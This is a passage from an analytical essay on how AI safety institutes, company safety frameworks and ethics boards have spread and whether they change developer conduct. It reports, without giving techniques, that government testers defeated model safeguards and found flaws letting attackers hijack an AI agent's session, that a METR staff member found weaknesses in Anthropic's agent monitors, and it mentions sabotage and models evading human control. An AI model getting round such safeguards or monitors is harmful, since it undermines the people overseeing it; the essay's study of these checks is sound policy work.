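By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a second change that had nothing to do with testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, had reported at the end of September that President Trump had signed an order on the wording agencies should use for AI and given his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term. The order almost certainly explains the name, and if so the centre adopted the term before the government had defined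 it.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, spoke of trust, and the government presented public trust as vital to the adoption of AI. The announcement did not cite any result as a reason for the change.

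Part of the reason for the new name must have been that two founding members no longer had "safety" in their own titles. The new name also describes more exactly what the members do together. But a network for measurement can succeed by measuring well whether or not safety improves, so it is harder to notice the kind of means-ends gap that Bromley and Powell described.

In 2024, Araujo and colleagues recorded complaints from critics of the first wave of institutes. Some thought the institutes neglected innovation and national competitiveness, while others thought they neglected fairness and bias. The American redesign took up the first complaint, and Britain expressly ruled out acting on the second. This pattern suggests that governments responded to criticism according to convenience rather than merit.

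### What the tests have changed

Most of what the institutes can show is output. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and NIST had announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. One evaluation, published in September 2025, found shortcomings and risks in the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, cited it in a letter arguing that the capacity to evaluate advanced AI would only become more important. His letter is evidence that the centre's output helps it win support, but it does not show whether any agency or company stopped using DeepSeek's models.

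The project with Scale is also an output, though a substantial one. The two partners built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. The government picked chemistry as the subject, experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale then tested about 30 leading models. FedScoop reported that they were right about half the time and that the best scored roughly 67%. A higher score is partly bad news, because a model that answers such questions well could also help a novice make something dangerous.

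The refusal results were more troubling. Researchers expected models to decline high-risk, low-benefit questions and answer low-risk, high-benefit ones, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve beneficial or harmful purposes. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check. If DualChem led a developer to change how its models refuse chemistry questions, that would be an outcome.

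Some outcomes of this kind are documented, mostly by the developers themselves. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described two security flaws that the American testers had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British testers sent more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI addressed some with engineering fixes and others by retraining its filters. Anthropic reported the same month that government testers had found a method that defeated its safeguards across many questions. The company redesigned part of the system instead of only blocking that method.

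These count as outcomes because companies changed products in response to what an institute found. They are the strongest results in the institutes' record, but they are small. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay outside researchers to look for flaws, so someone else might have found the same ones a little later, and nobody knows whether an attacker would have found them. Both accounts come from companies with an interest in appearing cooperative. Neither company described a release it had delayed or cancelled because of a government test, which is the effect most people have in mind when they ask whether institutes work.

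The British institute's report on trends in frontier AI gives a more indirect sign of the institute's influence. Its testers defeated the safeguards of every system they tried, but experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later. Developers had evidently improved their defences, but they had several reasons to do so apart from the institute, including their own frameworks. Two models are also thin evidence of a general trend.

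Institutes could also have an effect by changing what governments do. On 30 November, the AI Security Institute published a letter from its directors to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Straits Times reported that the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). On the same day, Burnham called for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027.

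The letter is an output that may have influenced policy, but the speech is not clear evidence that it did. The dates suggest coordination, and governments often publish expert advice to support something they have already decided to do. Burnham also had another prompt, because he said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. Still, the letter does not fit easily with the legitimacy explanation, since a body that existed mainly to reassure the public would be unlikely to announce that nobody can yet prove the safety methods work. However, warning of a grave problem could also help such a body argue for funding.

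The budget had just grown by £120 million. HM Treasury justified the increase by pointing to the institute's future activities, namely testing, research and technical standards, as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. In the same package, the Treasury put £165 million into a national biosecurity initiative, including a laboratory to detect biological threats. Britain has therefore not treated testing models as a substitute for stronger defences against disease, and it put more new money into the defences.

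### Access by permission and access by law

British and American testers can examine a model before release only with the developer's consent. The terms have improved since the slow start after Bletchley. NIST wrote in May 2026 that developers often hand over versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then find out what the model is able to do, which a refusal would hide. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, where officials can work on weapons questions that they could not put on an ordinary network.

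But a developer that voluntarily gives the government access can also withdraw it. NIST described the purpose of the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", and if the centre found something alarming, it could only tell the company and other parts of the government. ABC News drew a fair contrast with cars. The American road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. AI safety institutes test models and sometimes publish the results, but they cannot set binding standards.

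During 2026 the American centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August Congress began to ask why. Its director was hired in April and fired within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there, and that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help run the centre about six months earlier. In August the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*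 (2026).

Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the findings to suit the industry. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president might bring the centre prominence and money. Both could be right, but foreign governments can't learn from American tests they never see. In June a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). OpenAI has also asked for more support for the centre. A developer may sincerely want competent public testers and also prefer a single federal tester without powers to fifty state regulators.

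The EU is the exception because it has legal power over developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it, and impose the fines already described. These powers are inputs, and after four months it is too early to look for many outcomes. No developer needs the Commission's approval before a release, and the act mostly leaves models alone while they are still in research. European officials can therefore compel a company to cooperate, but mostly after the model is on sale. The main advantage of the British and American arrangements is that testers can see a model earlier if the company agrees.

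### The institutes against the predictions

| | What the institutes show | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Britain and the United States announced institutes in the month of the Bletchley summit, and Singapore designated its centre in the month of the Seoul summit. None could wait for results. | Mild pressure, or legitimacy |
| **Who is copied** | Mainly Britain, the host of the first summit, before it had much to show. | Legitimacy, or trust in British expertise |
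| **Adaptation to local needs** | Considerable: a regulator, a university centre, and networks of existing agencies. | Learning, or economy |
| **Implementation by late adopters** | Little public evidence either way. | None yet |
| **Response to bad results** | Governments changed names and mandates when political priorities changed. None is known to have redesigned its institute because of an evaluation. | Legitimacy, or pressure |

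Legitimacy scores highest, though not by much, and the row on adaptation counts against its usual prediction for late adopters. The idea that institutes are a façade fits the evidence less well. A government that wanted only a respectable label could have let the testing lapse when "safety" went out of favour in Washington. The Trump administration had no attachment to its predecessor's institute, yet it kept the tests and signed up more developers, so political support for the work was stronger than support for the label.

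The table can't distinguish between two possible explanations for this persistence. Officials may have concluded from the results that testing was worth having, which would be learning. Or they may have wanted the early knowledge of American and Chinese models' abilities that testing gives any government, whether or not it reduces harm. The second motive was at least present, since NIST listed an understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of its agreements.

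The table's evidence is weakest on how institutes respond to bad results, because there have been few. Kahn's doubts about the British agency appeared in August 2026 and the Treasury's extra money followed in October, but Kahn had not published an evaluation. The British institute's new warning about safety methods is closer to a real test, because it concerns methods that every member of the network examines. Members that are learning should change what they test for, or ask whether passing their tests means as much as they had assumed.

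## What the company safety frameworks copied and whether they bind

British and American testers can tell a developer that its new model is dangerous, but the developer's own safety framework determines what happens next. Frameworks are also better documented than institutes. Companies publish and date them, Anthropic keeps its old versions online, and outside researchers have scored all twelve against the same criteria. These records make it possible to trace what the companies took from one another and to ask whether the borrowed promises restrain them.

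### How the form travelled

Even the first framework, Anthropic's 2023 policy, borrowed its structure, which was loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that the American government uses for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Level 2 covered the models of the time and required precautions the company already took. Level 3 would apply once a model made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than a search engine or textbook does, or could act on its own to a limited degree. At that level Anthropic promised to maintain unusually strong security and not to release a model that still gave expert testers seriously dangerous help. It left level 4 and above to be defined later. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, it would have to pause training.

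Anthropic wanted others to copy the policy. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) describes good risk governance as "proportional, iterative, and exportable" and says its goal was to offer an example that others could draw on.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general form a week after Anthropic published its policy. METR proposed that a developer name the capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue, the protections that would contain them and the tests that would catch them early. The developer should also say what it will do if its protections fall behind, including pausing, and how outsiders can check. METR thought this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because development would stop only if tests showed danger. It acknowledged that this depended on accurate tests, which nobody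 could yet guarantee.

METR, which was promoting these policies, also predicted that they would spread as the learning explanation describes. It expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would compare and criticise the policies, developers would gain experience of following them, and regulators could later draw on practices that companies had tried.

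OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that it followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's name for the idea. Under Google DeepMind's framework, as under Anthropic's policy, the company tests models against thresholds of dangerous capability and ties safeguards to the results.

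The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) contains unusually direct evidence of borrowing. A footnote lists the documents that informed it: the British government's guidance, METR's comparison of frameworks, Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework and the reports of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Most of these record what other companies had promised or what experts recommended. To some extent, then, Google DeepMind could see others' decisions but not the reasons for them. It also had some results of its own, because its researchers had built tests for dangerous capabilities and tried them on its models before it published the first version.

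### The same headings over different promises

METR lists nine common elements of company safety frameworks. In December 2025, six of the twelve companies it covered had all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 (a company from the United Arab Emirates) and Microsoft. Amazon lacked only conditions for halting development. Naver and Nvidia had five elements each, and Cohere had four. The only elements all twelve shared were accountability, updating and a promise of safeguards on released models, and these restrict a company least. Nine companies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

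The frameworks differ more in their contents than in their headings. G42's list of dangers covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind's also includes harmful manipulation and models that evade human control. Cohere writes about malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and leaves out models that act autonomously because it considers the research on them immature. Someone who favours the learning explanation could say that Cohere adapted the framework to its own business, while a critic could say that it made a weaker promise under the same title.

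Companies also set different thresholds for the same danger. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons was significant help to someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI compares the help a novice would get from the model with the tools available in 2021. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. The same model could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not another's.

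Copying has since become easier. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a nearly complete framework for an imaginary developer, and it is in the public domain, so any company may reuse the text. The November 2025 version draws mainly on the EU's code of practice, and also on METR's comparison and California's SB 53, with a key showing which passages came from which source. The early company frameworks helped shape those rules, so a company that uses the template adopts a version of what its competitors promised in 2023.

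METR warns that it does not believe its template is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that it would not recommend the template if regulations did not require something similar. In bracketed notes, it tells companies to justify their own choices and cautions that the suggested safeguards may be too weak. A company could delete the notes, keep the text and end up with a framework that might not suit its own circumstances. METR has written a second template for companies with less advanced models, and it offers to advise developers directly. Because the templates are public, researchers could measure how much of their wording later frameworks repeat.

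### Scoring the twelve frameworks

Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, examined what the promises amount to. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas:

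- **Identification:** whether the company looks for known and unknown risks and works out how they could cause harm.
- **Analysis:** whether it says how much risk it will accept and sets measurable thresholds.
- **Treatment:** what safeguards it will use and how it will check them.
- **Governance:** who decides, who can object and who audits.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed it. They published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so anyone can dispute a score.

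| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
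| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The six companies with all nine of METR's elements scored between 18% and 34%, so you can't tell much about the strength of a company's promises from its headings. Companies also share the same gaps. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The median score on preventing a model from escaping human control was 6%. Only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive responsible for risk, and seven companies didn't mention an internal audit.

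Low scores don't prove that the companies are reckless. Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately demanding standard from industries with decades of practice, and three of them had helped write the paper it came from. They scored only documents, so a company with careful staff and a short document would do badly. They also checked whether a framework contains a promise without judging whether the promise is a good one, so a threshold set far too high to catch anything dangerous could still earn marks.

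Other raters rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while the SaferAI study put Meta slightly ahead. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third in the study. Its advice may have improved the framework, or the study's criteria may reward the kind of advice SaferAI gives.

### What the companies have not copied

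A company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying the best answer to each criterion from its competitors' published documents. G42 promises an annual external audit and has a formal risk committee, and Nvidia promises regular safety drills. Naver says it will test its models every three months, or sooner if their performance rises sixfold. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company is not one of the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading.

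If companies learned from one another as METR hoped, this gap should close, but its pattern gives some reason to doubt that it will close quickly. The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices combined score 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long used risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt them without waiting for new research. In risk analysis, the best practices combined reach only 39%, probably because nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks. The gap is therefore widest for the practices with the longest record elsewhere. Those practices also give someone the authority to tell a chief executive to stop, so self-interest could explain the omission as well as a failure to learn could.

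The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favours scores that were too generous, so 54% probably overstates what companies could copy from one another. A company far behind the leaders may promise an audit or a drill because it doesn't expect to need one soon. Seven of the frameworks were also less than a year old at the end of 2025. And no one has shown that a company at 54% would cause less harm than a company at 18%. Ignoring other companies' promises because there were no results to support them would fit the learning explanation.

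### Early and late adopters compared

Under the two-stage model, early adopters act to solve a problem and late adopters act to look proper. If that holds here, the three companies that had frameworks before the Seoul summit should have stronger frameworks than the nine that followed. The averages below are the author's calculations from the SaferAI scores.

| | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The nine later companies |
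|---|---|---|
| Identification | 27% | 13% |
| Analysis | 23% | 15% |
| Treatment | 35% | 16% |
| Governance | 32% | 19% |
| Overall | 29% | 16% |

The three early companies score higher on average in every area. Only three of the 220 possible groups of three companies from the twelve average 29% or more, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance grouping. But it comes from two of the early companies. The third, Google DeepMind, scored 20%, less than G42 and Meta, and scored lower on governance than seven later adopters.

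Google DeepMind may belong with the later adopters. It published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, and Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss it there, so it may have been responding to the summit. Moving it to the later group would widen the gap, to 34% for the two remaining early companies and 16% for the other ten.

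Other differences between the groups could produce the same result. The early companies build some of the most capable models, so they face more scrutiny and have more reason to think about severe risks. Money doesn't fully explain the gap, since Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are among the richest companies in the world and average 18%. Being a leading developer doesn't fully explain it either. Meta and xAI, the two later adopters that Stelling and colleagues count among the leaders, average 18.5%, which is much closer to the other late adopters' 15% than to the early companies' 29%.

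The most serious problem is that Stelling and colleagues scored later editions, namely Anthropic's fourth version, OpenAI's second and Google DeepMind's third, all from 2025. The early companies may have started with better frameworks or had more time to improve them. The order among the later companies also does not fit the model. Magic and Naver, which published before the deadline set at Seoul, average about 11%, while the seven that published in the month of the deadline average 17%. A fairer test would apply the same criteria to the first edition of every framework.

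So the comparison is consistent with the two-stage model but gives it little support. It also can't test the part of the model that matters most here, whether late adopters carry out less of what they promise.

### Promises that weakened

Revisions do not always improve a framework. Two companies changed theirs while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both scored lower afterwards. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give vetted testers and government agencies fuller versions of its publications. It also went from promising to notify law enforcement immediately to saying that it might.

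One of Google DeepMind's thresholds gave the example of a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress. The company replaced that threshold with a reference to "historical rates" and removed the names of the internal councils that would review decisions. Neither company clearly justified these changes. A company can have good reasons to simplify a document, and may have strengthened its private practice while doing so, but outsiders can't tell whether it has adapted its commitments or retreated from them unless it explains what it changed and why.

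Google DeepMind also added a comparison with its competitors, reasoning that releasing its own model adds little risk if other companies' models are equally capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI's framework and the version of Anthropic's that Stelling and colleagues scored contain similar clauses, and Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" has much the same effect.

The reasoning is sound for one company at a time. Suppose three restaurants each promise to keep the kitchen at least as clean as the dirtiest of the others. If one lets its standards slip, the other two may follow without breaking their promises, and none of them then has an obligation to recover. Each owner could truthfully say that one more dirty kitchen made little difference to the town. But a careful restaurant that held itself to a fixed standard would lose out if customers went to the careless one. That is a reason for a health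 code that applies to all of them, and the SaferAI study likewise concludes that companies may need some way to coordinate.

California can now fine a company for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The prospect of fines gives companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer promises.

### Anthropic's revision of 2026

Anthropic had followed a safety framework longer than any other company, so its revisions are the best place to look for signs of learning from results. In October 2024 it reported four shortfalls from the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and had replaced the autonomy test named in the policy without first amending the policy. Some tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. In one area, the tests could not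 establish the margin for further scaling that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that none of these had created more than minimal risk. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not rush them, and began to track the gaps in its methods. These changes count as learning because the company could name the experience behind each one, though this kind of learning usually makes rules easier to keep.

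A much larger revision, version 3.0, followed in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a response to two and a half years of experience and described what had worked. Anthropic said that the need to comply had pushed it to build better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content, and that it had put the level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks and that governments had begun to require them.

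Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments that the danger was real. Instead, its models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the result was ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards planned for later levels looked impossible for a single company to achieve.

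The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a public list of safety goals, which the company calls nonbinding and will grade itself against. It also adds a report every three to six months on the overall risk from Anthropic's models. It drops the commitment to pause if safeguards fall behind.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, shows that this commitment had never been absolute. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy started from strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax if others were lax, while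 the new one starts from less strict safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

#### Learning or retreat?

The case for learning is that Anthropic named specific results, changed the parts of its policy that those results concerned and kept what had worked. It did not lower any safeguard already in place. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They argue that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company would not honour, or using the escape clause and then having to argue that the added risk was small. They also welcome the risk reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally, and a new promise to make a serious effort to match a competitor's better safeguards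 where the cost is similar.

The first reason to see the new version as a retreat is its timing. One of Anthropic's old thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later the new version dropped that obligation and raised the threshold to a model that compresses two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had by then published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had not avoided the subject. But changing a rule shortly before it became burdensome is also what a company in retreat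 would do.

The main argument for dropping the pause was also old. In 2023 METR had already foreseen that cautious developers might stop while careless ones carried on. It suggested that a company could then continue if it told its staff, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Google DeepMind wrote in September 2025 that some safeguards would protect society only if every relevant company adopted them. Anthropic may have concluded from two and a half years of experience that governments would not solve this problem soon, but no test result showed that a pause was a bad idea.

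In the revision, Anthropic changed its thresholds and reporting largely because of what it learned from applying the policy. It dropped the pause because of what it expected competitors and governments to do, which is a judgement about pressure. That judgement may be correct. Williams and Freund think the collective problem is real and already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. Keeping existing safeguards is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the safeguards that Anthropic moved to its industry recommendations, such as protection against theft by hostile states, are the expensive ones.

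Williams and Freund came to see the update more favourably than they had at first, but they have other criticisms. They argue that a published report that risk is too high will attract less attention than a pause would have. Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and independent review of its reports was required only in narrow circumstances. They say the company could also have promised a minimum of staff or money for its safety goals, and that if only regulation can solve the problem, it should do more to get it.

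Anthropic addressed part of this in April 2026, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its board, the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. It also stated more plainly that it could still pause whenever it thought that was right. Both changes came from readers' comments or from concerns others had raised about oversight, so criticism may have prompted some changes that evidence about results could not.

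Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund also worry that some may now copy its weaker promises without its risk reports. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause, which fits this concern, although Google DeepMind had begun to weigh its risks against competitors' before Anthropic's revision. Imitation can weaken frameworks as well as spread them, with each company taking the others' retreat as permission.

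### Whether promises change conduct

Companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, before the safety frameworks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to steal to run the model. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Companies may protect their weights well but say little about it, since describing security can help an attacker. The study therefore shows that outsiders could verify little, but it is only indirect evidence that the companies did little.

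The evidence of a broken promise is firmer at xAI. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers report a model's test results, although its framework promised to share them. An early draft of that framework had also set thresholds for dangerous skill at cyberattacks. Grok 4's results exceeded them, and the final version, published the month after Grok 4's release, left them out. The draft was not yet binding, and xAI may have thought its thresholds badly chosen, but they did not restrain the company.

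The best evidence that the frameworks bind companies is Anthropic's statement that it built its filters for chemical and biological content to comply with its policy. This is the company's own account. In May 2025, when it activated the level 3 safeguards, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard in the policy's footnotes to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Even so, the company did design and pay for the filters. Other companies have since built similar ones, including some whose frameworks never mentioned Anthropic's levels.

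Outside checks have become more thorough. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. This is closer to an audit than a comparison of documents is, although the company still decides what the reviewers see.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and the section on automated research in its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic undergoes an outside compliance review about once a year, but it covers only procedure. The policy that Stelling and colleagues scored limited the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and under the 2026 version a third party still checks whether the company kept its main procedural commitments.

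A review of procedure would not detect means-ends decoupling. Anthropic could run every test on time, publish every report and pass the review even if its safeguards did less than anyone believed. This is a real possibility, because the company ran biological tests and still could not establish how great the risk was.

Anthropic introduced nonbinding goals in 2026, and in April it reported that it had met two of them. It had launched research projects on unusually strong information security and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the security goal with more detailed goals for the projects under way.

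These are modest steps. Anthropic chose the goals, graded itself, and may have planned the work before listing it. Meeting the goals also did not require Anthropic to hold back a model. A company would provide stronger evidence that frameworks bind if it said beforehand which test result would make it delay a model, and then delayed the model because of that result while a competitor was gaining ground.

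## What ethics boards and ethics teams changed inside companies

Ethics boards and teams are the oldest of the three cases. Many companies promised to build AI ethically, and appointed people to see that they did, several years before any AI company promised to hold back a dangerous model. Companies have had time to set these groups up, work with them, reorganise them and, in several cases, close them. Researchers have also interviewed dozens of the people who did the work, which gives an inside view that the public record of the institutes and frameworks mostly lacks.

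### Guidelines that agreed on the words

Ethics principles spread first. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents setting out such principles, published by companies, research institutions and public bodies, and sorted their contents by hand into eleven themes, according to the summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). Transparency appeared in 87% of the documents, justice and fairness in 81%, avoiding harm and responsibility in 71% each, privacy in 56%, and solidarity in only 7%.

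Jobin and colleagues saw a global convergence on the five most common principles, but the documents differed over what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. For example, two companies could both promise transparency, but one might publish a model's training data while the other told customers that they were talking to a machine. The later safety frameworks also shared headings but made unequal promises under them.

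The convergence has several possible causes. Broad principles are easy to adopt, so a company looking for legitimacy would choose them. Also, doing good, avoiding harm, justice and autonomy were already the standard principles of medical ethics, so many writers may simply have started from the same tradition. The search may also have overstated the convergence, because it covered only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek and would have missed guidelines that existed only in Chinese or Japanese. A principle could affect a product only if somebody had the job of applying it.

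### Three boards with different powers

Google wanted its external council to advise on hard questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. A dispute over the council's members ended it after nine days, but it would probably have had little influence anyway. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) point out in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* that the members were unpaid and would have met four times a year, and that Google's research and development teams were free to ignore their advice.

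Axon, the American company that makes Tasers, had an ethics board for its policing technology that lasted three years. The company paid members $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board. Nine of the eleven members resigned.

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, because Meta has agreed by contract to follow its decisions. Meta pays for the board through a trust that it funds several years in advance, and a committee of the board selects new members. If Meta broke the contract, it would probably have to pay compensation, but a court would be unlikely to make it follow the board's decisions. Critics have accused the board of avoiding controversial decisions. Its rulings concern what people post, a much narrower subject than how Meta designs its AI.

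### Telling a serious ethics office from a symbolic one

Critics called Google's council a case of ethics washing, a term modelled on greenwashing. Biddle and colleagues found that some writers define the term by a company's intentions and others by its behaviour, and chose behaviour because outsiders can observe it. In their definition, ethics washing means advertising a commitment to ethics and not acting accordingly.

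They then asked how an outsider could tell whether an ethics office is merely symbolic. They answered that an office must have power to be more than symbolic, meaning that it can get other parts of the company to do what they otherwise would not. They took three conditions for power from a 1971 theory of power inside organisations. The office must help the company cope with uncertainty, be hard to replace, and be central. An office is central if its work connects with that of other departments and closing it would quickly and seriously disrupt the company.

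Biddle and colleagues applied the theory only to Google's council, but it is easy to extend it to Meta's board.

| Condition | Google's external council | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| **Copes with uncertainty** | No. Its advice would not have settled any decision. | Yes, for disputed posts on which Meta would otherwise have to rule. |
| **Hard to replace** | Unclear, because it never did any work. | Partly. Meta could hire similar experts, but employees cannot give an outsider's verdict. |
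| **Central** | No. Google's products carried on without it. | Only in part. Its rulings bind Meta, but the company would go on moderating posts if the board closed. |

Google's council fails the test, as it should. Meta's board gets a mixed result, even though it can make Meta restore a post the company had removed. The problem is the centrality condition, which suits a department whose work the others need, such as the one that pays suppliers, but an overseer's job often includes slowing things down. A food inspector who can close a kitchen has power over it, even though the cooks would work faster without inspections.

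A restaurant needs its inspector's approval only because it can't legally open without it. Biddle and colleagues expect ethics offices to gain power in a similar way, when a company needs them in order to satisfy the public, customers, a government, or people it can't easily do without, such as major investors and scarce engineers. They acknowledge that such pressure is hard to sustain. Whether an ethics office passes their test therefore depends as much on the pressure the company faces as on the office's design.

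They also describe three kinds of office that have real power but still leave a company open to the charge of ethics washing. One is too small for the company it oversees. Another applies its principles only when convenient, for instance by letting a product skip review to meet a deadline. A third uses its power to cover up misconduct.

Outsiders rarely have the information to apply any of this, so Biddle and colleagues suggest asking the company whether the office can refuse a project, whether it has ever done so, what its budget is and who can dismiss its members. They argue that a company that advertises its ethics office has a duty to answer, and that a refusal is a reason to suspect the office is symbolic. They accept that this inference can be wrong. It may be wrong quite often, because companies restrict what their staff can say even where the staff take the work seriously. A company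 with a good press office could also give excellent answers even if its ethics office is symbolic.

### What ethics teams could and could not do

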